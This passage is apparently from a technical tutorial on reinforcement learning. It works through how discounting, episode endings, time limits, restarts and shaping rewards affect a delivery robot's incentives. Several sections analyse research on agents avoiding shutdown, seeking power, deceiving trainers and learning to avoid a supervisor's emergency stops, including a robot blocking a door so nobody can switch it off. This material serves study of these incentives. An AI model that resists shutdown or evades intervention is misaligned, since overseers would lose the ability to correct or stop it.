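The risk the agent would accept to make the investment depends heavily on γ. The investment saves 400 steps, so the agent would accept up to a 98% risk of never reaching the goal at γ = 0.99, but only about 4% at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.00004 if it is 1,000 steps away and 0.0024, about 56 times as much, if it is 600 steps away. Even a small chance of finishing early is therefore worth more than the certainty of finishing late.

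Whether the agent ever stops acquiring resources depends on how long each doubling takes. If each one takes another 100 steps, the total number of steps falls from 1,000 to 600, then 450, then 425. A fourth doubling would raise it to 462.5, so the agent stops after three. If a faster agent also acquires resources faster, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total falls to 600, 400 and 300, and approaches 200. Each doubling then saves time, so the agent continues until the next one would save less than one step.

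An optimal agent may take over computing power or a second robot to deliver a parcel sooner, even if someone else was using them. As with battery wear, it gives no weight to the use of these resources if the reward leaves it out. At γ = 1 with no per-step penalty or deadline, the agent has no reason to acquire anything unless doing so raises its probability of success.

### Short-sightedness, shutdown and power

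Some researchers have seen discounting as a possible safeguard. An agent that gives the future little weight has less reason to gather resources for later use or to make sure that nobody switches it off. *Open Problems with Myopia* considers the extreme case, an agent that gives no weight to later rewards. Such an agent should have no reason to deceive its trainers, because deception means giving up reward now to get more later.

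The post illustrates this with a button that gives the agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A completely short-sighted agent should press it. But if the −10 instead falls on every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know which step it is at will refrain once it puts the chance of being past step 1,000 above 10%. The post also notes that short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted reasoning.

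For an agent rewarded only on arrival, setting γ to 0 removes the pressure for speed by removing nearly all incentive to reach the goal. Every action is worth zero unless the robot is one step from the office. With any γ above zero, the agent again prefers the shortest safe route and will take 100 steps to save 500, because there is no nearer reward to pursue instead.

Short-sightedness does discourage an agent from acquiring resources if doing so immediately reduces its reward. Suppose the agent must give up 0.01 of reward at the start to cut the task from 1,000 steps to 600. The calculated gain from finishing early is 0.002 at γ = 0.99, so the agent declines. The gain is 0.181 at γ = 0.999 and 0.037 at γ = 0.9999, so it accepts. At γ = 0.99999 the gain is 0.004, and the agent declines again. The incentive is strongest at intermediate values of γ, where the agent looks far enough ahead to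 care about the goal but still discounts enough to care about the delay.

#### Rewards that never stop

The case for short-sightedness is stronger when an agent keeps collecting rewards for as long as it runs. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies such agents. Each state has its own reward, which the agent collects at every visit. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, so an agent that shuts down collects that state's reward at every step from then on.

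The researchers take a reward function, consider every way of shuffling its values among the states, and count how many shuffled versions make each action optimal, so the comparison does not assume a particular goal. They call an action optimal for "most" reward functions if it is optimal under at least as many shuffles as the alternative. They define a state's power as the agent's average optimal return from there over a range of reward functions, leaving out the starting state's reward and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ to keep power finite as γ approaches one. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

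Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every discount factor from zero to one. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states relabelled, then the first action leads to more power and is optimal for most reward functions. This result also requires some conditions on which states the agent can reach by other actions. But Turner and colleagues say the necessary symmetries are hard to satisfy. The copy has to match the timing of every visit to a state, so a set of rooms one step further away doesn't qualify.

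*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives its main result on shutdown for γ = 1, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an unlimited future. Only the states where the agent ends up matter, because the time it takes to reach them doesn't affect that average. A running agent usually has many places where it could settle, while shutdown is just one, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. In *Pac-Man*, for example, staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

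Turner and colleagues prove that an action that leads to strictly more power at a discount factor of γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to one, but they leave open whether that action is also optimal more often. They conjecture that agents with γ near one would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that heavier discounting may change which kind of power an optimal agent accumulates. Agents with γ near zero might gather short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal agents might gather long-term power.

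Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hallway. From the hallway, it must move at the next step to one of nine rooms and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Shutting down is optimal if its reward exceeds (1−γ) times the hallway's reward plus γ times the best room's reward. The hallway's reward averages 0.5 and the best room's averages 0.9, so shutdown is optimal for a fraction 0.5 − 0.4γ of reward functions. That fraction is half at γ = 0, 14% at γ = 0.9 and about 10% at γ = 0.99. Short-sightedness makes the agent more willing to shut down in this example, but most of that effect is gone at the discount factors designers commonly use.

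Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, reach a similar result for agents that have learned a goal in training. They assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random from the goals that fit its behaviour in training. The agent then meets a new situation in which it can shut down. All rewards are zero or positive, and shutdown pays its reward only once.

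The proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. If the discounted number of visits to that state is more than one, the swap turns a goal that favours shutdown into one that favours avoiding it. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to at least n that don't, so at least n/(n+1) of goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. More states qualify as γ approaches one.

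The requirement on γ is fairly weak. If the agent can reach a state in k steps and stay there, the discounted number of visits is γ^(k−1)/(1−γ). It follows that a state qualifies if it is at most 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, or at most 459 steps away at γ = 0.99. In the nine-room building, every room qualifies at any γ above 0.5, so at least 90% of the goals favour avoiding shutdown.

The other assumptions are more restrictive. The agent must be unable to reach any training state from the new situation, and rewards must be zero or positive, which rules out the per-step penalty that many goal-reaching tasks use.

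Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions what this kind of counting can establish. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem for all discount factors implies that most reward functions favour entering it. This replacement would then easily solve the problem of shutdown, unless sophisticated agents would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same. If they would, the number of states doesn't tell us much about what agents will do.

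Thorstad also points out that an agent maximizes its own reward function, not shuffled versions of it, so facts about the shuffled versions don't directly predict its behaviour. Turner and colleagues similarly concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. And an agent that avoids shutdown, or prefers to keep its options open, need not pursue anything that would disempower people. These are good objections to reading the theorems as forecasts, but they don't affect the mathematics, including how the results depend on γ.

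#### A single goal

We know the delivery robot's reward, so we can work out its incentives without counting reward functions. Shutting down before delivery is worth 0, and delivering the parcel is worth γ^T, which is positive for every γ above zero. Shuffling the rewards would only move the goal to a different state. If the goal could be the hallway, any of the nine rooms or the shutdown state itself, then shutdown would be optimal in one case out of eleven, whether γ is 0.1 or 0.99. Heavier discounting made the agent with rewards in every state more willing to shut down, because an attractive shutdown reward could outweigh a better one further away. It doesn't have this effect on a robot with a single goal elsewhere, which gets nothing for shutting down.

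γ does change how much return an agent loses to a delay, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of agent. Suppose an agent that earns 1 for each step it spends at the goal takes a ten-step pause, during which it collects nothing. The pause lowers its return by 9.6 at γ = 0.99 and by 10 without discounting. The same pause lowers the delivery robot's return by 0.078 at γ = 0.99 and by nothing without discounting.

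Turner and colleagues' results suggest that for most reward functions, a robot crossing a room would avoid immediately breaking a vase, since a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. The delivery robot gains nothing from those options. If it gets the same reward for arriving whether or not the vase is intact, and walking around the vase takes one extra step, an optimal robot with γ below one knocks the vase over.

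## How the end of an episode changes the incentive

Under most rewards, though not the sparse goal reward, it matters whether a fall ends the delivery robot's episode. Everything after the end of an episode has a value of zero, so ending it early lowers the agent's return if the remaining rewards would have been positive and raises it if they would have been negative. Positive rewards therefore encourage the agent to delay the end of the episode, while negative rewards encourage it to end the episode in any way it can, including by falling.

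Suppose the owner closes the shortcut, so that the corridor is the only way to the office, but the robot can still get to the top of the stairs. The robot gets a reward of −1 per step and +10 on arrival, without discounting. Taking the 20-step corridor gives a return of −20 + 10 = −10. If the robot falls down the stairs at step 5 and the fall ends the episode, the return is −5, so the optimal policy is to fall deliberately. Discounting at γ = 0.99 barely changes the two returns, which become −10.0 and −4.9.

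The designer can prevent this by setting the arrival reward above 15, by setting the penalty for a fall above 5, or by letting the episode continue after the fall so that penalties keep accumulating. The required arrival reward grows with the length of the route, so a reward that works in a small building can fail in a large one. If the corridor took 200 steps, for example, the arrival reward would have to exceed 195 to keep the robot from choosing the stairs.

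If the sign of the per-step reward is reversed, the robot receives 1 per step as well as 10 on arrival. At γ = 0.99, delivering the parcel returns 26.4 and walking in circles forever returns 100, so a robot that maximizes return never delivers the parcel.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

In a task that never ends, adding the same number to every reward changes all returns equally, so the best policy stays the best. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, point out that this addition changes the problem when the task has episodes. A policy with longer episodes collects the added number more times.

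Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove an extreme version of this effect for an idealized agent that knows its environment exactly. They define death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and takes no more actions, and show that the agent behaves as if death were a permanent state with zero reward. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 is therefore enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. No computer could run the most general agents in this theory, but the argument depends only on the reward being zero after death, and the delivery robot's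 reward is also zero after an episode ends.

Designers can create this incentive without deliberately choosing the reward's sign. In adversarial imitation learning, a program called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from an expert, and the learner's reward depends on D. Two common choices are −log(1−D), which is never negative, and log(D), which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) observes that these methods implicitly assign zero reward after an episode ends, so the first formula favours long episodes and the second favours short ones.

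Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when an agent gains by delaying the goal. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives 1 for each expert action and 0 for anything else. An agent can copy the expert until just before the goal and then alternate between a wrong action and a right one, collecting 1 every second step and never finishing. From that point, taking the expert's last action gives a return of 1, while the loop gives a discounted return of γ/(1−γ²). The loop's return is at least as high once γ reaches 0.618, and it is about 50 at γ = 0.99.

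Jena and colleagues tested agents on five small grid tasks, and those with the positive reward succeeded at most 3% of the time. They also tried a constant negative reward that contained no information about the expert. With this reward, agents always reached the goal in an empty room where it was the only exit. In a room with four doors, any of which ended the episode, agents headed for the nearest door, which was the correct one in 38% of test runs. They never succeeded at a task that required opening a red door before a blue one, because opening the blue door ended the episode even if the red door was still closed.

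*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* proposes learning a reward for the state after an episode ends instead of leaving it at zero. This removes the automatic advantage of long or short episodes, but Jena and colleagues object that it doesn't distinguish a good ending from a bad one. The method succeeded only 26% of the time in the four-door room. Their own reward, log(D) − log(1−D), can be positive or negative. It succeeded 91% to 100% of the time across the five tasks, though with only three training runs for each.

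That reward doesn't work on every task. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, tested it on six simulated control tasks, and it failed completely on three of the walking and hopping robots. The always-positive reward worked on all six tasks. Its bias towards survival is harmless when surviving is most of the task. The always-negative reward worked on only two, a running robot called HalfCheetah and a reaching arm. This fits the role of endings, since the walking robots' episodes end when they fall, while HalfCheetah's standard episodes continue even if it flips over.

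Ending an episode in the wrong place can also keep an agent from finishing a task that penalizes every step. White describes a taxi that receives a penalty of 1 per step, plus a little for turning, until it has collected a passenger and driven to a destination. In one version, the discount factor drops to zero whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger aboard. The taxi collects the passenger, then drives off and immediately turns back, repeating this indefinitely, because returning cuts off all further penalties for a total penalty of 2.6, which is less than the penalty for completing the trip.

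### How a time limit reopens the gamble

With the stair shortcut open again, an undiscounted penalty of 1 per step makes the optimal robot avoid it if the penalty continues forever after a fall. A time limit makes the total penalty for falling finite. If there is no arrival reward and the episode stops at 50 steps, the corridor returns −20. The shortcut returns −10 in 95% of episodes and −50 in the rest, for an average of −12, so the optimal robot takes the shortcut. If a fall instead ends the episode at step 5, the shortcut's average return rises to −9.75.

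If a fallen robot has to wait until the episode reaches its step limit, the corridor is the better route only when that limit exceeds 210 steps. Raising the limit doesn't change which route is better if a fall ends the episode, because a fallen robot never reaches the limit.

Vasan and colleagues avoid giving the agent this relief by continuing the episode after a timeout, with a reset and a penalty. For the delivery robot, suppose a reset returns it to the start and carries a penalty of 20. The shortcut's average return is then −13.7, which is still higher than the corridor's. The reset penalty would have to exceed 140 to change that. A fall down the stairs no longer leaves the robot stuck for good, because the reset always returns it to the start, so the robot treats a fall as lost time. That is accurate if someone will also pick the robot up when it falls after deployment.

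With an undiscounted sparse goal reward, a time limit instead acts as a deadline. The corridor is worth 1 if the robot has 50 steps but 0 if it has only 15, while the shortcut is worth 0.95 either way. The robot hurries only when the safe route would take too long, so an undiscounted reward with a generous deadline is one possible way to remove the pressure for speed.

### Paying the agent to stay at the goal

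If the agent receives 1 for every step it spends at the goal and can stay there forever, arriving one step sooner adds 1/(1−γ) times as much to the return as it does under the sparse goal reward, which is given only once, on arrival. At γ = 0.99, reaching the office at step 19 instead of step 20 adds 0.83 to the return, compared with 0.0083 under the sparse goal reward.

The robot still ranks the two routes the same way, but if its reward also includes a penalty for energy use, it will now accept a penalty up to 100 times as large to save a step.

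In episodes of fixed length, reaching the goal sooner gives a higher return even without discounting. In a 50-step episode, the corridor leaves 30 steps at the office, for a return of 30. The shortcut leaves 40 steps in 95% of episodes, for an average return of 38. Both returns are 50 higher than under the per-step penalty, which gives −20 and −12, because the reward is 1 higher at each of the 50 steps. The two rewards are equivalent here because every episode has the same length, so this difference is the same for every return.

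Ongoing reward also gives the agent a reason to protect its access to that reward. Suppose that at each step in the office there is a 1% chance that someone switches the robot off for good. At γ = 0.99, this cuts the value of being there from 100 to about 50. If nobody could switch it off while it was away, an optimal robot would leave the office for up to 68 steps to eliminate the risk, perhaps by blocking the door. A robot whose episode ended on arrival would gain nothing from eliminating the risk.

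Ending an episode at the goal also has a drawback, because the agent then ignores whatever comes next. When White ended the episode at the pickup, the taxi took the highest-reward route to the passenger but had to make more turns afterwards, for a total reward of −8 instead of −7.7. Multiplying later rewards by 0.1 instead of zero at the pickup was enough to produce the better route. For the robot arm, Vasan and colleagues end the episode only when the fingertip is at the target and almost stationary.

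### Automatic restarts

Training software usually starts a new episode as soon as the last one ends. If reward is measured per unit of time across these restarts, an agent that reaches the goal sooner scores higher, even with no discounting (γ = 1) and no per-step penalty.

Suppose the delivery robot receives 1 per parcel, a fall ends the episode, and every restart takes 5 steps. The robot delivers one parcel every 25 steps by the corridor, or 0.040 per step. On the shortcut, a successful trip and restart take 15 steps, while a fall and restart take 10. The shortcut therefore averages 0.95 parcels every 14.75 steps, or about 0.064 per step. The corridor earns more per episode (1 versus 0.95), but the shortcut earns about 60% more per step.

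The robot risks falling because it restarts quickly after a fall. Taking the corridor would earn more reward if restarts took more than 185 steps, or if the penalty for each fall were greater than the reward for 7.2 parcels.

*Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, 2020) proves that the return per episode equals the average reward per step multiplied by the average episode length, including any time spent restarting. A policy can therefore raise its reward per step by shortening its episodes, even if the return per episode falls.

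The two objectives agree when the agent cannot affect episode length. *Optimistic Q-learning for average reward and episodic reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that if every episode lasts exactly H steps, the average reward per step is the return divided by H. A delivery robot that had to wait until step 50 for its next parcel, however early it arrived, would prefer the corridor again.

Restarting a task at random times works like discounting. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that if the task restarts with probability 1−γ at every step, the average reward per step is 1−γ times the discounted return, so the two measures rank policies the same way.

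#### Which objective training uses

Automatic restarts don't by themselves make training optimize reward per step. Most algorithms for episodic tasks assign a value of zero after termination, so finishing early earns no credit for rewards in the next episode. Huang derives a formula for improving a policy from individual steps sampled across many restarts, but it still optimizes return per episode because the value of each action includes only rewards from that action's episode.

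Training optimizes reward per step when the algorithm treats a restart as an ordinary transition and maximizes the long-run average reward. *RVI-SAC* (2024) has to treat restarts this way for walking robots that can fall. If a fall ended the episode for good, the robot would earn zero reward from then on, and its long-run average would be zero however well it had walked. The method instead restarts the robot and subtracts a penalty, called the reset cost, from its reward.

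A discounted algorithm can have nearly the same effect if it carries value across restarts. At γ = 0.999, the delivery robot chooses the corridor when each episode counts separately. When the rewards of later episodes count too, the shortcut is worth about 64 and the corridor about 40, so the robot chooses the shortcut.

Wan and colleagues trained four algorithms on five simulated running robots, both with and without counting the rewards after a reset. They then ran all the policies for 10,000 steps with automatic resets and a penalty of 10 for each reset. The policies trained with later rewards counted received more reward per step in 16 of the 20 comparisons and needed more resets in 13. The effect was largest for a humanoid robot. With the SAC algorithm, counting later rewards raised the humanoid's average reward per step from 6.2 to 8.0 and its resets from 1.4 to 163.5.

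For that humanoid, raising the reset penalty from 1 to 100 cut resets from 215 to 2 and barely lowered the reward, not counting the penalty. Higher penalties didn't reduce resets in every task, and the robots had to run forward rather than reach a goal. But the humanoid results closely match the delivery example, because risky behaviour is worthwhile when restarting has little downside.

### Why the agent needs to see the clock

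Pardo and colleagues argue for showing the agent the remaining time, and they support this with a simple example. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. Jumping gives a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap gives a reward of -1. The best policy is to jump on the last step. An agent that can't observe the remaining time can't learn this, and the best it can do is never jump.

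In Pardo and colleagues' queue of cars, the acceptable risk depends on the time left. With unlimited time, a driver who stays in the queue always reaches the exit, in 18 steps on average, while one who overtakes at every step arrives only 35% of the time. With nine places to go and nine steps left, staying in the queue succeeds 0.2% of the time and overtaking 13%. In their experiments, an agent that could see the clock learned to adjust its overtaking to the time left. Agents without a clock settled on fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves, which varied with the random seed used in training.

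A hopping robot that was told how much time remained learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. This gained it extra distance, and the fall that followed came too late to reduce its reward. If the limit exists only for convenience in training, this behavior serves no purpose in the actual task.

### Mistaking a cut-off for an ending

Many algorithms learn the value of a state by moving their estimate towards a target of r + γ·v(s′), the next reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. This is called *bootstrapping*. At termination the target is just r, but it should keep the γ·v(s′) term when the episode ends at a cut-off that exists only for training.

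If the software marks a cut-off as termination, the algorithm learns from a mixture of both targets. Its value estimates are then too low when future rewards are positive and too high when they are negative. For example, the delivery robot at the foot of the stairs receives a reward of −1 per step, without discounting. With a limit of 50 steps, it lies there for 45 steps before the episode is cut off. An algorithm that treats the cut-off as termination, and has no information about the time step, learns that each step has a 1 in 45 chance of ending the episode. It values the state at −45, when the true value is minus infinity, and so learns to take the shortcut. If the algorithm bootstraps at the cut-off instead, the estimate keeps falling until the corridor becomes the better choice.

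Pardo and colleagues tested this on a small grid with one goal worth 50 and another worth 20, where training episodes lasted at most three steps. An agent that treated the limit as an ending always went to the nearer goal. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go for the more valuable goal, even from squares too far away to reach it in one training episode. In another test, a hopping robot trained on episodes of a few hundred steps learned to keep hopping for a million steps.

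They also found that the mistake can make old experience misleading. As an agent improves, it may reach the time limit more often or less often, so the mixture of targets in its stored experience no longer matches its current behaviour. On a difficult maze, learning deteriorated quickly as the store grew, and bootstrapping at the limit removed almost all of this effect.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard practice for algorithms that learn from stored experience. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes software for this kind of calculation, warns that after a cut-off the next value in memory belongs to the following episode. The program therefore has to supply the value of the interrupted episode's last state separately.

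Another approach is to let training episodes run past the nominal limit until the missing rewards hardly matter. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates how many extra steps this takes. If rewards are at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the discounted rewards after a cut-off could total up to 100, and it takes 459 extra steps to bring that maximum below 1.

The same error affects how designers judge a finished policy. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) points out that assuming every timed-out attempt would never have reached the goal makes a policy look worse than it is. This would most underrate a slow but reliable policy, so an evaluation with a short time limit can favour hurried policies even if the reward doesn't.

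Designers also have to decide which events other than timeouts count as endings. Driving agents often train in episodes that end at a collision, and *ReBound* (2026) shows that the learned values then include only rewards up to the first collision. The agent therefore does not learn how much reward it could still get after a reset.

How the end of an episode is marked is especially important when a person stops the agent. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor who could trigger an emergency stop. In one test they set the additional reward to zero everywhere, so training should have left the original policy unchanged. But they marked each stop as termination, and the lander learned to avoid stops, until it rarely landed successfully. A stop cut off everything the policy could still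 earn, and that loss outweighed the incentive to behave like the original.

Pronovost and colleagues therefore treat a stop as a cut-off and bootstrap from the state where it happened. The learned values then continue as if nobody had intervened, and a stop lowers them only by whatever penalty the designer attaches to it. If stops were marked as termination instead, a delivery robot that gets a reward of −1 per step and nothing for arriving would learn to provoke the supervisor into stopping it as early as possible.

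## How shaping rewards change the incentive

With a sparse goal reward, an agent has nothing to learn from until it first reaches the goal. Designers therefore often add a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that guides learning towards the goal, such as a bonus for every step that takes the delivery robot closer to the office. They add it only to speed up training, but the agent maximizes the sum of all its rewards. Some shaping rewards leave the best policy unchanged, while others make the agent hurry more or give it an incentive never to finish.

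### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that does not change which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be a guess at how promising the state is. A step from s to s′ then earns, on top of the task's own reward, a bonus of

γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

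The proof consists of adding up the bonuses. In an episode of three steps, their discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)].

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps it is

γ^T·Φ(final state) − Φ(start).

The term with γ^T shrinks to zero if the task never ends and the potentials are bounded. If the task does end, the term is zero as long as the final state has a potential of zero. In both cases, the total bonus depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount.

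The bonus therefore preserves the speed pressure as well. Suppose the delivery robot starts at a potential of −20, and both the office and the foot of the stairs end the episode with a potential of 0. At γ = 0.99, the bonus raises the corridor's return from 0.818 to 20.818 and the shortcut's from 0.859 to 20.859. Because both returns rise by 20, the robot still takes the stairs, and saving a step is worth as much as before.

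Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that this holds even if the designer knows some moves are impossible, provided the agent might be able to choose between any two possible next states. A different kind of bonus may still be harmless in a particular building, but the designer has to check whether it is.

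The bonus does change how the agent learns. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that a simple Q-learning agent with this bonus behaves like one without it whose value estimates start at Φ instead of zero, at least under the usual rules for choosing actions. A good potential therefore gives the agent a head start in learning.

### Potentials left over at the end

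Trouble starts when the final state keeps a potential other than zero. Suppose γ is 0.95, a goal 20 steps away gives a reward of 1, and a failure 5 steps away ends the episode with no reward. The designer gives the goal a potential of 10 and the failure state a potential of 8, perhaps because it is close to the goal. Leaving out −Φ(start), which is the same either way, the returns are

- goal: 0.95^20 × (1 + 10) = 3.94
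- failure: 0.95^5 × 8 = 6.19

Failing gives the agent a higher return than reaching the goal, even though the goal has both the reward and the higher potential, because the agent reaches the failure state 15 steps sooner. Reaching the goal would give the higher return at any discount factor above about 0.979.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, traced this error to the leftover term γ^T·Φ(final state). In one of his examples, an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 scores higher than an ending with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10 whenever γ exceeds 10/99. He fixes this by counting the potential as zero in whatever state an episode ends. Cancelling the last bonus doesn't work, because the leftover term then depends on the potential of the state just before the end.

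Even if an episode can end only at the goal, a nonzero potential there changes how much the agent gains by arriving sooner. The return is γ^T·(R + Φ(goal)) − Φ(start), so with R = 1 and Φ(goal) = 10, the pressure for speed is eleven times as strong as it would be with Φ(goal) = 0. If Φ(goal) were below −R, reaching the goal would lower the return, and the agent would avoid it forever.

An ordinary per-step penalty fits the same pattern. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to using a constant potential, except at the end of an episode. At γ = 0.99, a potential of 100 everywhere gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 per step. Because the goal also has a potential of 100, this penalty creates the same incentive as adding 100, or 1/(1−γ),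 to the goal reward. Setting the goal's potential to zero would remove the extra pressure for speed, because the discounted total of the shaping rewards would then be −100 on every route, however long.

Whether the potential should also be zero at a time limit depends on how the algorithm treats the cut-off. Grześ recommends zero there, as do Müller and Kudenko, which is right if the algorithm counts no reward after the cut-off. If the algorithm bootstraps, its value estimate for the last state is already lower by Φ, which cancels the leftover, so the potential should stay. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) keep it in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. In their 324-step episodes at γ = 0.99, the leftover was at most about 4% of the largest potential.

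#### What a zero potential costs

Setting the final potential to zero preserves the optimal policy, but it can mislead an agent that is still learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a strip of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode without a reward. The potential was the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it equaled −1 at the start. It was set to zero whenever an episode ended, whether the agent had reached the goal or not.

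Halfway to the goal, an agent that steps into the lava moves from a potential of −0.5 to 0 and earns a bonus of 0.5. The best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonuses add up to the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never optimal. But an agent early in training hasn't learned this yet. In the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in the lava with this bonus, compared with 23% without it. When the potential used the walking distance around the lava instead, 29% did, and the agents learned the task faster than without a bonus.

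A zero final potential also gives all failed episodes the same return under a sparse goal reward, whether the agent nearly succeeded or never moved. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) trains two learners at once to provide more lasting guidance. One receives bonuses with nonzero final potentials and chooses the actions. The other learns from the same experience using only the original reward, and the designer keeps its policy. With a suitable algorithm, this second policy converges to the optimum for the original reward.

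*Tev* (2026), which covers long tasks with an automatic pass-or-fail check, deliberately gives up the guarantee. It rewards changes in a progress score that reaches 1 only if the check passes, so a near miss earns more than a complete failure. Without discounting, the rewards sum to the final score minus the initial one, so any attempt that passes still outscores any that fails. Discounting can reverse that ordering. At γ = 0.99, an attempt that goes from 0 to 1 at step 100 is worth only 0.37, less than one that jumps to 0.9 on its first step and stays there.

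### Paying for progress

A designer may prefer to pay plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the γ. In a discounted task, this small change matters. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) gives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1−γ)·Φ(s′).

The bracketed part is the potential-based bonus, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, so any change must come from the remaining term. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, that term is a penalty of (1−γ) times the remaining distance at every step, which gives the robot an extra reason to get close quickly. At γ = 0.99, the robot in effect loses 0.20 per step when it is 20 steps from the office and 0.10 when it is 10 steps away.

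On a direct 20-step route with 1 unit of progress per step, the progress rewards have a discounted total of 18.2. Waiting one step at the start delays all of them and lowers that total by 0.18. It also lowers the discounted value of a goal reward of 1 by 0.008. The progress rewards therefore make the loss from waiting about 23 times as large as it would be with the goal reward alone. Without discounting, the progress rewards add up to the starting distance on every successful route, so they add no pressure for speed.

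Pressure for speed doesn't always make the robot take more risks, because a robot that falls also loses the progress reward it had yet to earn. Suppose both routes steadily reduce the distance to the office from 10 to 0, and the robot earns 1 per unit of progress. At γ = 0.998, the goal reward alone favours the corridor. Adding the progress reward doesn't change that if the stairwell, where the robot risks falling, is at step 5. If the stairwell is at step 9, however, the robot has already collected most of the progress reward when it gets there, and the shortcut has the higher expected return, 10.79 compared with 10.77 for the corridor.

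Rewarding plain progress can also make an agent too cautious. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms using a learned estimate of progress from 0 to 1. They show that maximizing plain progress is equivalent to maximizing the discounted sum of the progress values themselves, so an arm that has nearly finished its task has a reason to stay where it is.

This is the same incentive as before, because each increase in progress equals the decrease in distance. The agent gains by making progress early and then protecting it. Suppose a robot arm has a part 90% inserted, and a final push will either complete the insertion or permanently ruin the part. Under the progress reward alone, the agent gains 0.1 if the push succeeds and loses 0.9 if it fails, so pushing is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. With a goal reward and a potential-based bonus,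 pushing is worthwhile if it has any chance of success.

On three tasks with real robots, Tan and colleagues found that the average success rate fell from 85.0% to 41.3% when they removed the potential-based form. Without it, the robots learned to reach states that were good enough and stopped there.

The potential-based version offsets the extra pressure for speed by giving an agent with a negative potential a small reward for standing still. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids, an agent at the starting distance earned 0.01 per step for turning on the spot or bumping into a wall. In one setting, 3 of 10 agents never learned the task, and their timed-out episodes yielded more undiscounted reward than successful ones. The cause of these failures remains unknown. The reward for standing still seemed a likely cause, but 2 of 10 agents still failed when the researchers shifted the potential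 to penalize standing still.

### Bonuses that an agent can collect again

Suppose an agent has to choose between a goal worth 1 and a 10-step loop that pays 0.1 at the start of each lap. The loop is worth

0.1 + 0.1·γ^10 + 0.1·γ^20 + … = 0.1/(1 − γ^10).

At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 1.05, so the agent does better to circle forever than to reach the goal, even immediately. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth only 0.15, and the agent rushes to a nearby goal. At γ = 1 the loop's value has no limit. Raising the discount factor to make the agent less hurried may therefore produce an agent that never reaches the goal.

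Heavy discounting doesn't reliably prevent looping either, because it also shrinks the value of a distant goal. If the goal is 20 steps away, reaching it is worth more than looping only when γ is between about 0.915 and 0.986.

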